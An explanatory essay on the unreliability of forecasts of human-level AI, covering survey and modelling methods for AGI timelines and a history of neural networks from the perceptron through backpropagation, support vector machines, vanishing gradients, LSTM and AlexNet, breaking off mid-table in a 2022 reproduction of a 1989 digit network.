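# Why estimates of AI progress are unreliable: neural networks in the 1990s, algorithmic insight and the date of human-level AI

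## What is an estimate of AI progress, and what would make it reliable?

An estimate of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement about how capable machines are now, or how capable they will be by some date. People most often ask when there will be human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well. Researchers have offered dates for it since soon after the field got its name at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT expected the problem to be "substantially solved" within a generation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Governments and companies now plan around such dates. How reliable the dates are depends partly on who estimates them and how, and partly on what AI progress consists of.

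### A network that reads digits

Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. An early machine of this kind, Cornell psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, had 400 light sensors, which fed about 1,000 units and a single output.

Suppose a neural network has to read handwritten digits. A scanner divides each image into a grid of 20 by 20 squares and records the darkness of each square, which gives 400 numbers. The next layer has 100 units. Each unit multiplies every one of the 400 numbers by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing anything negative with zero. Ten output units, one for each digit, process the results in the same way, and the highest output counts as the answer. The network then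 has 400 × 100 + 100 × 10 = 41,000 weights. These weights determine the network's answer for any image, without a programmer writing down what a 7 looks like. They start out random.

Training is the search for better ones. It needs thousands of images, each with the right answer attached. The program runs an image of a 7 through the network, compares the ten outputs with the correct ones (1 for the seven, 0 for the rest) and expresses the mismatch as a single number, the error *E*. Backpropagation then computes, for each weight *w*, how much *E* would change if *w* were slightly larger; in calculus this is the derivative ∂*E*/∂*w*. The computation starts at the output and works backwards, because a weight in the first layer affects the error only through the layers after it. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

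*w* (new) = *w* (old) − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*

where *η* sets the size of the step. After enough rounds the network can read digits that were not in its training set. Yann LeCun, who joined AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1988, worked there on networks that read characters, and American banks soon used the technique to process checks.

Training a neural network requires compute, data and an algorithm. Compute is the amount of arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per example, so a network with 41,000 weights needs 246,000 operations for one image, and about 3 × 10¹¹ for 60,000 images shown twenty times each. The data here are labelled images. The algorithm determines how the units connect, how the program measures the error, and how it changes the weights. A better algorithm can reduce the compute and data needed. LeCun's networks, for example, applied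 one small patch of weights across the whole image, so they did not have to learn the same pen stroke separately for every position on the page.

Even the researchers who produced recent AI progress have only opinions about how much each input contributed. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how much slower AI would have advanced if the previous ten years had brought only half as much of a given input. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the price of computing would have hurt progress most, and that less progress in algorithms or less effort by researchers would have hurt it least, but the differences were modest. The answers are rough evidence at best, because so many people replied "no difference" or "all progress lost" that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misread the question. The inputs are also hard to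 separate, since cheap computing lets researchers try more algorithms.

### What a timeline forecasts

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive, and a careful one gives a probability distribution rather than a single year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a typical example. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel of AI experts whether, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, the most common other name for human-level AI) exists. To qualify, a commercial system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median date was 2050, with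 a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

The figure people repeat, 2050, is easy to misread. Someone who held all these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The date by which they would give AGI a 50% chance would be some years later, when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%.

The definition of human-level AI can by itself shift the estimate by decades. The clearest example is the journal version of the researcher survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, who in October 2023 questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One group was asked when unaided machines would accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group was asked the same about every *occupation*, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart,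 even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks and the two events should therefore happen close together.

Grace and colleagues do not know why. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the occupation question followed questions about specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed timelines in 2024, suspected that the word "automation" made some respondents think of machines already in use in the economy, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. Smaller changes to a question also affect the answers. People asked to name a year for a given probability put the 50% point for all tasks 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

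Some forecasts that seem to disagree about dates are therefore compatible, because they date different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by its human authors, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed and when it visibly affects society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The term "AGI" does little to clarify which event is meant, because, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, its meaning has shifted as it has spread beyond the technical literature.

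### Five ways to arrive at a date

The most direct method is to ask experts. This assumes that people who are good at building AI, or at forecasting other things, are also good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. Some organisations therefore turn to superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-range questions, or pool predictions from anyone who wants to take part, as the website Metaculus does.

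A second method is to estimate what fraction of the way to human level AI has already come. A researcher who thinks their field has come a fifth of the way in the five years they have worked in it can infer that twenty years remain. This assumes that the researcher can tell how far away human level is and that progress will continue at the same rate. When Grace and colleagues applied this calculation to their respondents' answers, the median was 19 years, compared with 24 when they asked directly about all tasks and 93 when they asked about all occupations.

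Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever raised a measure in the past will keep raising it, and that the forecaster knows which level of the measure matters. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when the "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI that a leading AI company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In the simplest version of the forecast, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI already makes programmers at these companies twice as fast, that the amount by which this speed-up exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that the automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. If today's speed-up is 1.2, the upper end of what one study by the evaluation group METR measured, the same calculation gives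 33 months. The automated coder would also cover only one profession, well short of all intellectual work.

Other forecasters calculate when enough compute will be available, and assume that the methods to use it will exist by then. The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model of 2020, which estimates the necessary training compute from biology. According to the research group Epoch AI, these estimates range from 10²⁴ operations, the low end for what a brain performs in a human lifetime, to 10⁵², the high end for what evolution performed to produce the human brain. Cotra then projected hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when a developer could afford that much compute, and her median was 2052.

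The last method uses base rates, which measure how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The estimate depends on which past cases count as comparable. One can treat each year of AI research since 1956 as a failed attempt. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of success within the next *m* years, after *n* failures, of *m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). In 2020, after 64 failures, the chance of success by 2036 would be 16 ÷ 81, or about 20%. But the rule also implies even odds of success in the first year, which is absurd. Tom Davidson, who worked out the approach in detail, started from a lower figure, and Epoch AI's summary of his model shows only an 11% chance by 2050.

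### Bias, scatter and overconfidence

Estimates can be unreliable in different ways, which need different remedies. One is bias, or error in a consistent direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found this kind of error. Most groups had expected too little progress, and superforecasters and the general public were furthest off. Averaging more people's forecasts does not remove an error they share. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a warning sign of bias, because a forecaster who can guess the direction of the next revision should have made it already. Between 2022 and 2023, the surveyed date for AI being able to do all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. But a 2012–13 survey had put a similar milestone at 2040, so the estimates have not consistently moved earlier.

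Scatter is disagreement between forecasters, and it persists even when they answer the same question. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. Discussion does not necessarily reduce the disagreement. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters debated questions about catastrophic risk for four months. At the end, according to Convergence Analysis, the median superforecaster gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050, and the median AI expert gave it 46%.

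Estimates vary even more between sources. A 2026 snapshot of Metaculus has a median of November 2030 for the first "general AI", with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That entire range falls before 2039, the year by which the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving, even assuming it arrives this century. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but it is unclear how much. Metaculus requires robotic skills, which the institute's definition leaves out, but its tests of intellectual ability are easier than the institute's requirement of mastering every desk job. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reports on experts who think that superintelligence, AI well beyond human level, could arrive as soon as 2027.

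A forecaster is overconfident if their ranges are too narrow, whatever the midpoints. Over many forecasts, about half of the outcomes should fall inside the forecaster's 50% ranges; if only a fifth do, the ranges are too narrow. Brendan Halstead, another of the AI Futures forecasters, allowed for overconfidence in his own work. With his inputs, the group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%, partly to account for "unknown unknowns". The size of the cut is a guess, because human-level AI arrives only once and, as Sarma and colleagues note, forecasters have no resolved cases on which to check their calibration.

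Readers can make a related mistake with survey charts by taking a narrower band to mean a more certain date. The band around the average forecast in Grace and colleagues' surveys narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because almost four times as many people replied, which made the estimate of the average opinion more precise. The respondents agreed with each other no more than before, and the date was no more certain.

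### Compute can be counted, missing ideas cannot

Anyone who knows the size of the digit reader and the number of images can calculate in advance that it will need 3 × 10¹¹ operations. A company can use the same kind of calculation to decide how many chips to order for a far larger network. Chip factories and data centres take years to build, so forecasters can already see part of the next few years' compute in budgets and construction sites. For algorithms, they can measure how fast known methods have improved and extend the trend, but they can't list the ideas that nobody has had yet, so they can't tell how many are missing, if any.

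This difficulty probably explains much of the difference between the methods' estimates. In Epoch AI's 2022–23 comparison, Cotra's compute model had a median of 2052, whereas Davidson's base-rate model had not reached 50% by 2100. Epoch AI interprets the late dates as mostly representing futures in which human-level AI needs "several as-yet-unforeseen breakthroughs", while models like Cotra's extrapolate from inputs that people already understand.

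The forum post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from around the start of 2025, explicitly ties its timelines to the rate of breakthroughs. Its target is AI that can replace people, at a competitive cost, in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, breakthroughs on the scale of the best recent ones come only every few years, and AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. The author expects that reaching the target within three or four years would take at least one such breakthrough a year. The evidence for either pace was thin, because the author counted one in the two years before the post.

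## Why did neural networks rise and fall twice before 2012?

Most AI researchers twice gave up on neural networks, the method behind today's AI. They took up the networks in the late 1950s and had largely dropped them by 1969. They returned to them after 1986, lost interest again in the late 1990s, and came back for good after 2012. At each turn, well-informed people made confident statements about what the networks could become, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic.

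### The perceptron and its publicity

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) held a press event in Washington to announce that it was funding Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron. The machine did not exist yet, so Rosenblatt simulated it on the Weather Bureau's IBM 704 computer. He showed the program 100 squares, placed at random on the left or right of its field of view, and it identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

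*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains how little the program had done. It compared images by how much they overlapped on its grid of sensors, ignoring their shape. It could therefore tell left from right, but it could not recognise that a square on the left and a square on the right were both squares. If Rosenblatt had scattered triangles and squares of similar size over both sides, the program could not have told them apart.

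Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", but some of the claims were his own. He told the New York Times that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that instant translation of speech was only one more step away, though a difficult one. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* also attributes to him the claim that brains could one day "reproduce themselves on an assembly line". ONR also had reason to welcome the coverage. Marshall Yovits, who managed the funding there, told Olazaran that a government agency needs publicity to keep public support.

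Rosenblatt was much more careful in his technical writing. His 1962 book ends with a list of fifteen unsolved problems. The two he found especially baffling were how to separate a figure from its background and how to recognise abstract relations, such as one object lying inside another. Someone who read only the newspapers would have formed a very different estimate of the perceptron's progress from someone who read only the book.

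### What one layer cannot compute

Marvin Minsky had gone to school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx, and the two argued publicly at conferences around 1960. In about 1963, Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician who had just joined him at MIT, began working on proofs of what perceptrons could not do. Both later acknowledged that funding was part of their motive, since they thought neural network researchers were attracting money for ever bigger machines that were getting nowhere. Their book, *Perceptrons*, came out in 1969.

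The simplest of the problems it made famous is exclusive-or: given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A unit with a single layer of weights computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold *θ*. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ *θ* |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ > *θ* |
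| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ > *θ* |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ ≤ *θ* |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*θ*. Since *θ* is not negative, 2*θ* is at least as large as *θ*, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ must exceed *θ*. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all four, and training cannot find a solution.

Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves this problem. Suppose this "hidden" unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the total. With *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1 and *θ* = 0.5, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the output is always correct.

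Rosenblatt's machine had units between its sensors and its output, but their incoming connections were fixed, and only the last layer of weights learned. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how much of the image each intermediate unit would need as input. To decide whether the number of black squares is odd or even, at least one unit must take input from the whole image. This is the parity problem, and exclusive-or is its two-square case. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece, the units must take input from more and more squares as the image grows, and from many hundreds each on a grid of 100 by 100. The network was supposed to have the advantage of combining simple local observations, but with such units it no longer does so. Minsky and Papert added that an ordinary computer program could solve both problems easily.

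The theorems in *Perceptrons* are correct, but they concern only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. The book contains no comparable proof for networks with more layers, only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", which Minsky and Papert invited others to confirm or reject. Researchers already knew that networks with extra layers could represent exclusive-or, but they lacked an efficient way to train such networks because they could not work out how to adjust a weight whose effect on the output passed through later units.

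### How a result about one layer discredited the rest

Many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the approach was a dead end. Papert himself wrote in 1988 that AI researchers had used it to show that neural nets were "universally bad". Those who built the networks had read it differently. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out in 1970 that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He accused Minsky and Papert of treating a "temporary handhold" as the finished structure. Bernard Widrow, who had led a rival project at Stanford, thought the theorems were irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had been building.

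By then hardly anyone was left to argue for neural networks. Widrow had moved on to antennas and telephone systems. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran out of neural network funding in 1966 and turned to robots. Rosenblatt carried on, but ONR's grants were typically only $40,000 or $50,000. He never won the far larger sums that ARPA (now DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, was spending on symbolic AI, which programs computers to manipulate symbols by explicit rules. American science funding grew more slowly from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget restricted military funding to research with direct military relevance. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

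Olazaran concludes that the book was the final push in a crisis already several years old, and that its mathematics did not require anyone to abandon networks with more layers. His evidence for this is good. He also makes a stronger claim, drawn from the sociology of science, that the winning side appears superior because the controversy has ended, so its apparent superiority cannot explain why the controversy ended. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, he attributes the standard interpretation of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI, with its money and authority.

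That is harder to accept as a full explanation, because his own interviews and documents show a real technical obstacle. In 1962 Rosenblatt had listed training the earlier layers among his unsolved problems, and the two Stanford groups had worked on it too. More money would have paid for more attempts, but Yovits, who had supported Rosenblatt, doubted that a larger machine would have helped at the time.

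### Winters in the rest of AI

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest in AI, or in one approach to it, collapse after disappointed hopes. Neural networks went through one several years before what is usually called the first AI winter. That winter began around 1973, when the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. The government then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities, and DARPA cut its AI spending at about the same time. The cuts fell largely on robotics and symbolic AI, whose supporters had won the argument against Rosenblatt. Historians disagree about how severe this winter was, and one, Nils Nilsson, counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

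The boom of the early 1980s was in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The Digital Equipment Corporation used one to work out the components for customers' computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, and then the market for expert systems collapsed.

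Muehlhauser (2016), who read histories of the field and tracked down old predictions for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found only one period, from 1956 to 1973, that clearly fits the popular story in which researchers promise human-level AI, fail, and promise it again some years later. Even some of the best-known evidence from those years is doubtful. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky did forecast in 1967 that a generation would be enough.

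Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about commercially useful expert systems, though he calls the evidence mixed. One piece of evidence for this view is that the collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. He warns that the collection may be unrepresentative because the people who compiled it drew heavily on a few social circles. Another piece of evidence is that AI researchers of the time worried openly about excessive expectations. They introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, while the boom was still growing.

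If Muehlhauser is right, the history gives less reason to dismiss present forecasts than people often suppose. Someone who argues that experts have announced human-level AI many times, and have always been wrong, is counting one clear episode several times. The expert systems boom is still evidence that investors can overrate an AI technique, but most of those investors were not betting on a date for human-level AI.

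### Backpropagation and the second boom

A few researchers kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, many of them in Europe and closer to neuroscience than to AI. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, the missing rule for adjusting earlier layers, could train networks with hidden units. They were not the first to discover the basic idea, as the newsletter Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* notes, but their work made it popular. Backpropagation needed units whose output changes gradually, because the calculation uses the slope of the output and a hard threshold like Rosenblatt's has no usable slope.

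The programs written by Rumelhart and his colleagues could learn problems that the perceptron could not, though slowly. One small network learned exclusive-or after seeing each of the four cases 558 times. Another learned parity for four inputs after 45,200 presentations. In a new edition of their book in 1988, Minsky and Papert questioned whether this was a good result and doubted that the method would cope with larger problems. Rumelhart and his colleagues were optimistic, based on many simulations. All of the problems they had tested were tiny, so the experiments could not show whether the method would work on larger ones.

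NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to pronounce English, impressed a wider audience. It took in seven letters at a time and produced the sound of the middle one, using 80 hidden units and about 18,000 weights. After about twelve hours of training on a text of 1,024 words, it got 95% of the sounds in that text right, and 78% in a further passage from the same speaker. DECtalk, a commercial program that used hand-written rules, still performed better. Enthusiasts replied that NETtalk had taken a summer to develop and DECtalk fifteen years. DECtalk's inventor objected that the comparable part of his system had taken only three years.

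Two researchers at MIT estimated that the field grew from 200 people to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. A 1985 meeting in Santa Barbara had 60 participants, and one in San Diego two years later had at least 1,500. DARPA, which had neglected neural networks for two decades, commissioned a five-month review. Its manager, Jasper Lupo, reportedly told a conference in 1988 that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb".

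The review itself, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989), is far more sober. Widrow, who directed it, warned in his introduction that hype was making the field's serious work controversial. The reviewers learned of 77 applications, found many redundant and others uninteresting, and picked eleven for closer study. They expected neural networks to fill a niche alongside other kinds of computing. They estimated that the computers of the day could simulate about ten million connections a second, while a fly's nervous system handled a billion. They also warned that too little was known about how long large networks would take to train on real problems.

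A proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme followed the review, but DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months. Its deputy director of research, Craig Fields, openly called this a gamble. He said that small networks had shown small performance on small problems, and that people believed large networks would show large performance on large problems, but the theory was not good enough to support that belief. The belief proved right about 25 years later, though Fields was right that there was little evidence for it in 1988.

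### Support vector machines and the decline of the 1990s

When Olazaran finished his thesis in 1991, he expected that neither neural networks nor symbolic AI would be rejected outright this time. By the mid-1990s, neural networks had a practical success in LeCun's cheque reader. Understanding AI, citing the journalist Cade Metz, reports that it at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States. But LeCun and others had little success with larger and more complicated images, for reasons involving computing power, data and technique. Meanwhile, a new competitor had appeared, from statistics rather than symbolic AI.

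Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues developed the support vector machine in the early 1990s at Bell Laboratories, where LeCun also worked. Like the perceptron, it learns a single layer of weights, which it applies to a large set of fixed features calculated from the input. Exclusive-or shows why these features help. Adding the product *x*₁*x*₂ to the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ as a third feature turns the four cases into points in three-dimensional space: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (1,1,1). A plane can then separate the cases that need a 1 from those that need a 0.

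Many planes would separate the two classes, and the support vector machine chooses the one with the widest margin between it and the nearest examples on either side. Here that plane is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*x*₁*x*₂ = 0.5. The numbers are the same as in the network with a hidden unit, because the product equals 1 exactly when that unit would switch on. But a neural network has to learn what its hidden unit should detect, while the support vector machine has the product from the start.

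In general, write *φ*(*x*) for the list of features of an example *x*, and label each example *y* = +1 or −1. The method finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that

minimise ½‖*w*‖² subject to *y*(*w* · *φ*(*x*) + *b*) ≥ 1 for every example.

The distance from the boundary to the nearest example is 1/‖*w*‖, so smaller weights give a wider margin. A practical version allows some examples to break the condition but penalizes them for it. The examples that lie on the edge of the margin or break the condition are called "support vectors", and they alone determine the boundary.

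The computer does not have to list the features, because the calculation uses them only in products between pairs of examples, *φ*(*x*) · *φ*(*x*′), and a formula called a kernel gives those products directly. For digit images made of 400 numbers, the kernel (1 + *x* · *x*′)² covers every number and every product of two numbers, over 80,000 features, but needs only about 400 multiplications per pair of images.

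Researchers had good reasons to like support vector machines. Training one minimises a quantity that has a single lowest point, so two laboratories with the same data and settings get the same answer. A neural network starts from random weights and may give a different result each time. Its user must also choose the number of layers and units, the step size and when to stop, whereas a support vector machine needs a kernel and a few settings. Support vector machines also had a better theory, which related the width of the margin to the expected error on new examples, even when there were far more features than examples.

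In their 2003 paper *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote that neural networks had been extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour in the previous five years. This was partly because people thought that training them took "arcane black magic". They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, had remarked that having "neural networks" in a submission's title correlated negatively with acceptance, while "support vector machines" correlated positively.

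Simard and colleagues give no figures for this correlation, and it does not prove prejudice, since the papers on neural networks may have been weaker on average. Either way, young researchers choosing a topic had a reason to avoid neural networks.

But on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, neural networks at least kept level with support vector machines, the method that replaced them. In a comparison by Simard and colleagues, the best network from LeCun, Bottou and colleagues' *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998) misread 0.7% of the test images and the best support vector machine 0.6%, a difference of about ten images. Simard and colleagues' own network misread 0.4%, the best result known at the time. Part of its lead came from extra training images, which they made by distorting the originals as an unsteady hand might.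 With simpler distortions, such as rotation and skewing, their network misread 0.6%, the same as the best support vector machine.

### The return

Hinton, by then at the University of Toronto, never accepted the general verdict on neural networks. In 2006 he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train "deep" networks, which have many layers, by first training one layer at a time on unlabelled data and then adjusting the whole network together. This revived some interest in deep networks. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a network to recognise speech on Nvidia graphics chips, and the quality of the results surprised him.

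Most of the field remained unconvinced. The Understanding AI article describes an AI course its writer took at Princeton in the autumn of 2008, where the lecture on neural networks left the impression that they were a backwater. In the same building, Fei-Fei Li's team was assembling ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Li wanted a far larger set of images for any method to learn from, and was hardly thinking about neural networks. A mentor had told her that she was taking the idea too far.

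ImageNet attracted little notice when it came out in 2009, so Li turned part of it into an annual competition, with 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011. In 2011 fewer teams entered and the winner barely improved on the 2010 winner, and Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition. Its five best guesses included the correct category for 85% of the images, ten percentage points more than the previous winner's. Li was incredulous. She later wrote that most people in her field had thought of the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". When Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, LeCun stood up and called it "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". Within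 months Google paid $44 million for the company that Hinton and his students had formed.

LeCun had particular reason to be pleased, because AlexNet was designed much like his own networks of the 1990s. The one he described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable weights, and AlexNet had 60 million.

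## What was missing in the 1990s: ideas, data or computers?

AlexNet resembled LeCun's much smaller networks, which suggests that earlier neural networks had mainly lacked computing power and training images. In the late 1990s, most machine learning researchers would have blamed the method itself, because they thought backpropagation could not make good use of many layers. The difference matters to forecasters because they can project the price of computing but not when a new idea will arrive.

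### Why the error signal fades

The complaint about backpropagation had some basis. In a 2019 interview excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2019), Hinton recalled that it was a big disappointment in the 1980s that researchers could not train networks with many hidden layers, except on fairly simple tasks such as reading handwriting.

The reason is easiest to see in a chain with one unit per layer. Each unit multiplies the previous unit's output by a weight *w* and puts the result *a* through a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that many networks then used:

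*σ*(*a*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*))

The output always lies between 0 and 1, and the slope of the curve is *σ*(*a*) × (1 − *σ*(*a*)). The slope reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the output is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 at an output of 0.9 and to below 0.01 at 0.99.

Backpropagation works out how much the final error would change if *a* changed slightly at a given unit. Call this the unit's error signal, *δ*. A small change in *a* at layer *k* changes that unit's output in proportion to the slope, and the weight on the next connection then scales the effect on layer *k* + 1. So

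*δ* (layer *k*) = slope (layer *k*) × *w* × *δ* (layer *k* + 1).

Every step back through the network therefore multiplies the signal by a slope and a weight. If the weights are 1, each step leaves at most a quarter of the signal. At most about a thousandth remains after five layers, and about a millionth after ten. Each weight is adjusted in proportion to this signal, so the first layer learns about a million times more slowly than the last. In practice the first layer keeps its random starting weights, and the later layers can only use what those weights compute.

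Sepp Hochreiter, a student in Munich, described this "vanishing gradient" in his diploma thesis in 1991, and Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi analysed it in 1994. They studied recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and use their previous outputs as input. Each time step acts as another layer, so a recurrent network processing 100 items behaves like a network with 100 layers. If a quarter of the signal survived each step, the signal from the end of the sequence would reach the beginning at 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ of its original strength.

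Hochreiter (1998) explained in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* why the obvious remedies fail. Larger steps speed up every layer equally, so the last layers overshoot long before the first ones have moved. Only weights above 4 could in principle compensate for the sigmoid's small slope, but large weights tend to push units onto the flat ends of the curve. With a weight of 8 and a previous output of 1, for example, the slope is about 0.0003 and the signal shrinks to 0.3% in a single step. If the units stay near the middle of the curve, the same weight doubles the signal at every step, and training becomes unstable. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013), in *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks*, credit the 1994 analysis with setting out both the vanishing and the "exploding" gradient problems.

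### How researchers kept the signal alive

In a real network each layer has many units, and the signal reaches a unit along many paths at once. With random starting weights some contributions are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and the sum of *n* of them grows only with √*n*. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of *s*, the typical factor per layer is

slope × *s* × √*n*.

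With 100 units per layer, a slope of 0.25 and *s* = 0.1, this factor is again 0.25. With *s* = 0.4 it is 1, and the signal stays the same size as long as the units stay near the middle of the curve. Choosing the starting weights according to the number of connections therefore removes much of the problem and requires no extra computing. LeCun's digit network of 1989 already scaled its starting weights this way.

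Another remedy is to replace the sigmoid with a rectified linear unit, which outputs *a* when *a* is positive and zero otherwise, as in the digit reader described at the start. Its slope is 1 for every positive *a*, so an active unit passes the signal back without shrinking it. An inactive unit passes nothing back, but different units are active for different images, so most of them still learn.

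Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber changed the architecture of the network itself. Their long short-term memory (LSTM), which appeared as a technical report in 1995 and in a journal in 1997, contains cells that keep a running sum:

new content = old content + gate × new information

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set so that irrelevant items stay out of the cell. The old content enters the sum unchanged, so the slope of the sum with respect to that content is 1, and the error signal can travel back through 100 steps at full strength.

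Hochreiter compared LSTM with older methods on a simple memory test. The test used two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols. Within each sequence those two symbols matched, so the network had to remember the first to predict the last. With a gap of four steps between them, one of the standard methods succeeded in 78% of trials at its best setting, after about a million sequences. With a gap of ten, it never succeeded, even after five million. With a gap of 100, LSTM succeeded in every trial, after about 5,000 sequences.

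This is the best evidence that an idea was missing. In the older methods, the signal shrinks exponentially with the length of the gap, so a computer a thousand times faster would have extended their reach by only a few steps. But LSTM was in print by 1997, when most of the field was losing interest in neural networks, and it did not stop the decline. The idea also spread slowly to other kinds of network. Researchers did not use the same principle to train ordinary, non-recurrent networks with hundreds of layers until 2015.

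### A 1989 network with 2022 methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to measure how much modern ideas would have improved LeCun's 1989 digit-recognition network. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"*, a set of exercises for students repeating Karpathy's experiment, describes the network as possibly the earliest practical use of one trained end to end by backpropagation. It had 9,760 weights. LeCun's group trained it on 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels, going through the set 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation. The trained network misclassified 5.0% of the 2,007 test images.

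Karpathy's laptop did the same training in about 90 seconds, some 3,000 times faster, and his version misread 4.09%. He then made a series of changes, keeping each one as he added the next, without enlarging the network:

| Change | Passes through the data | Test error | Images misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (re-run of the 1989 network) | 23 | 4.09% | 82 |
| New error measure | 23 | 4.38% | 87 |
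| New rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 3.59% | 72 |
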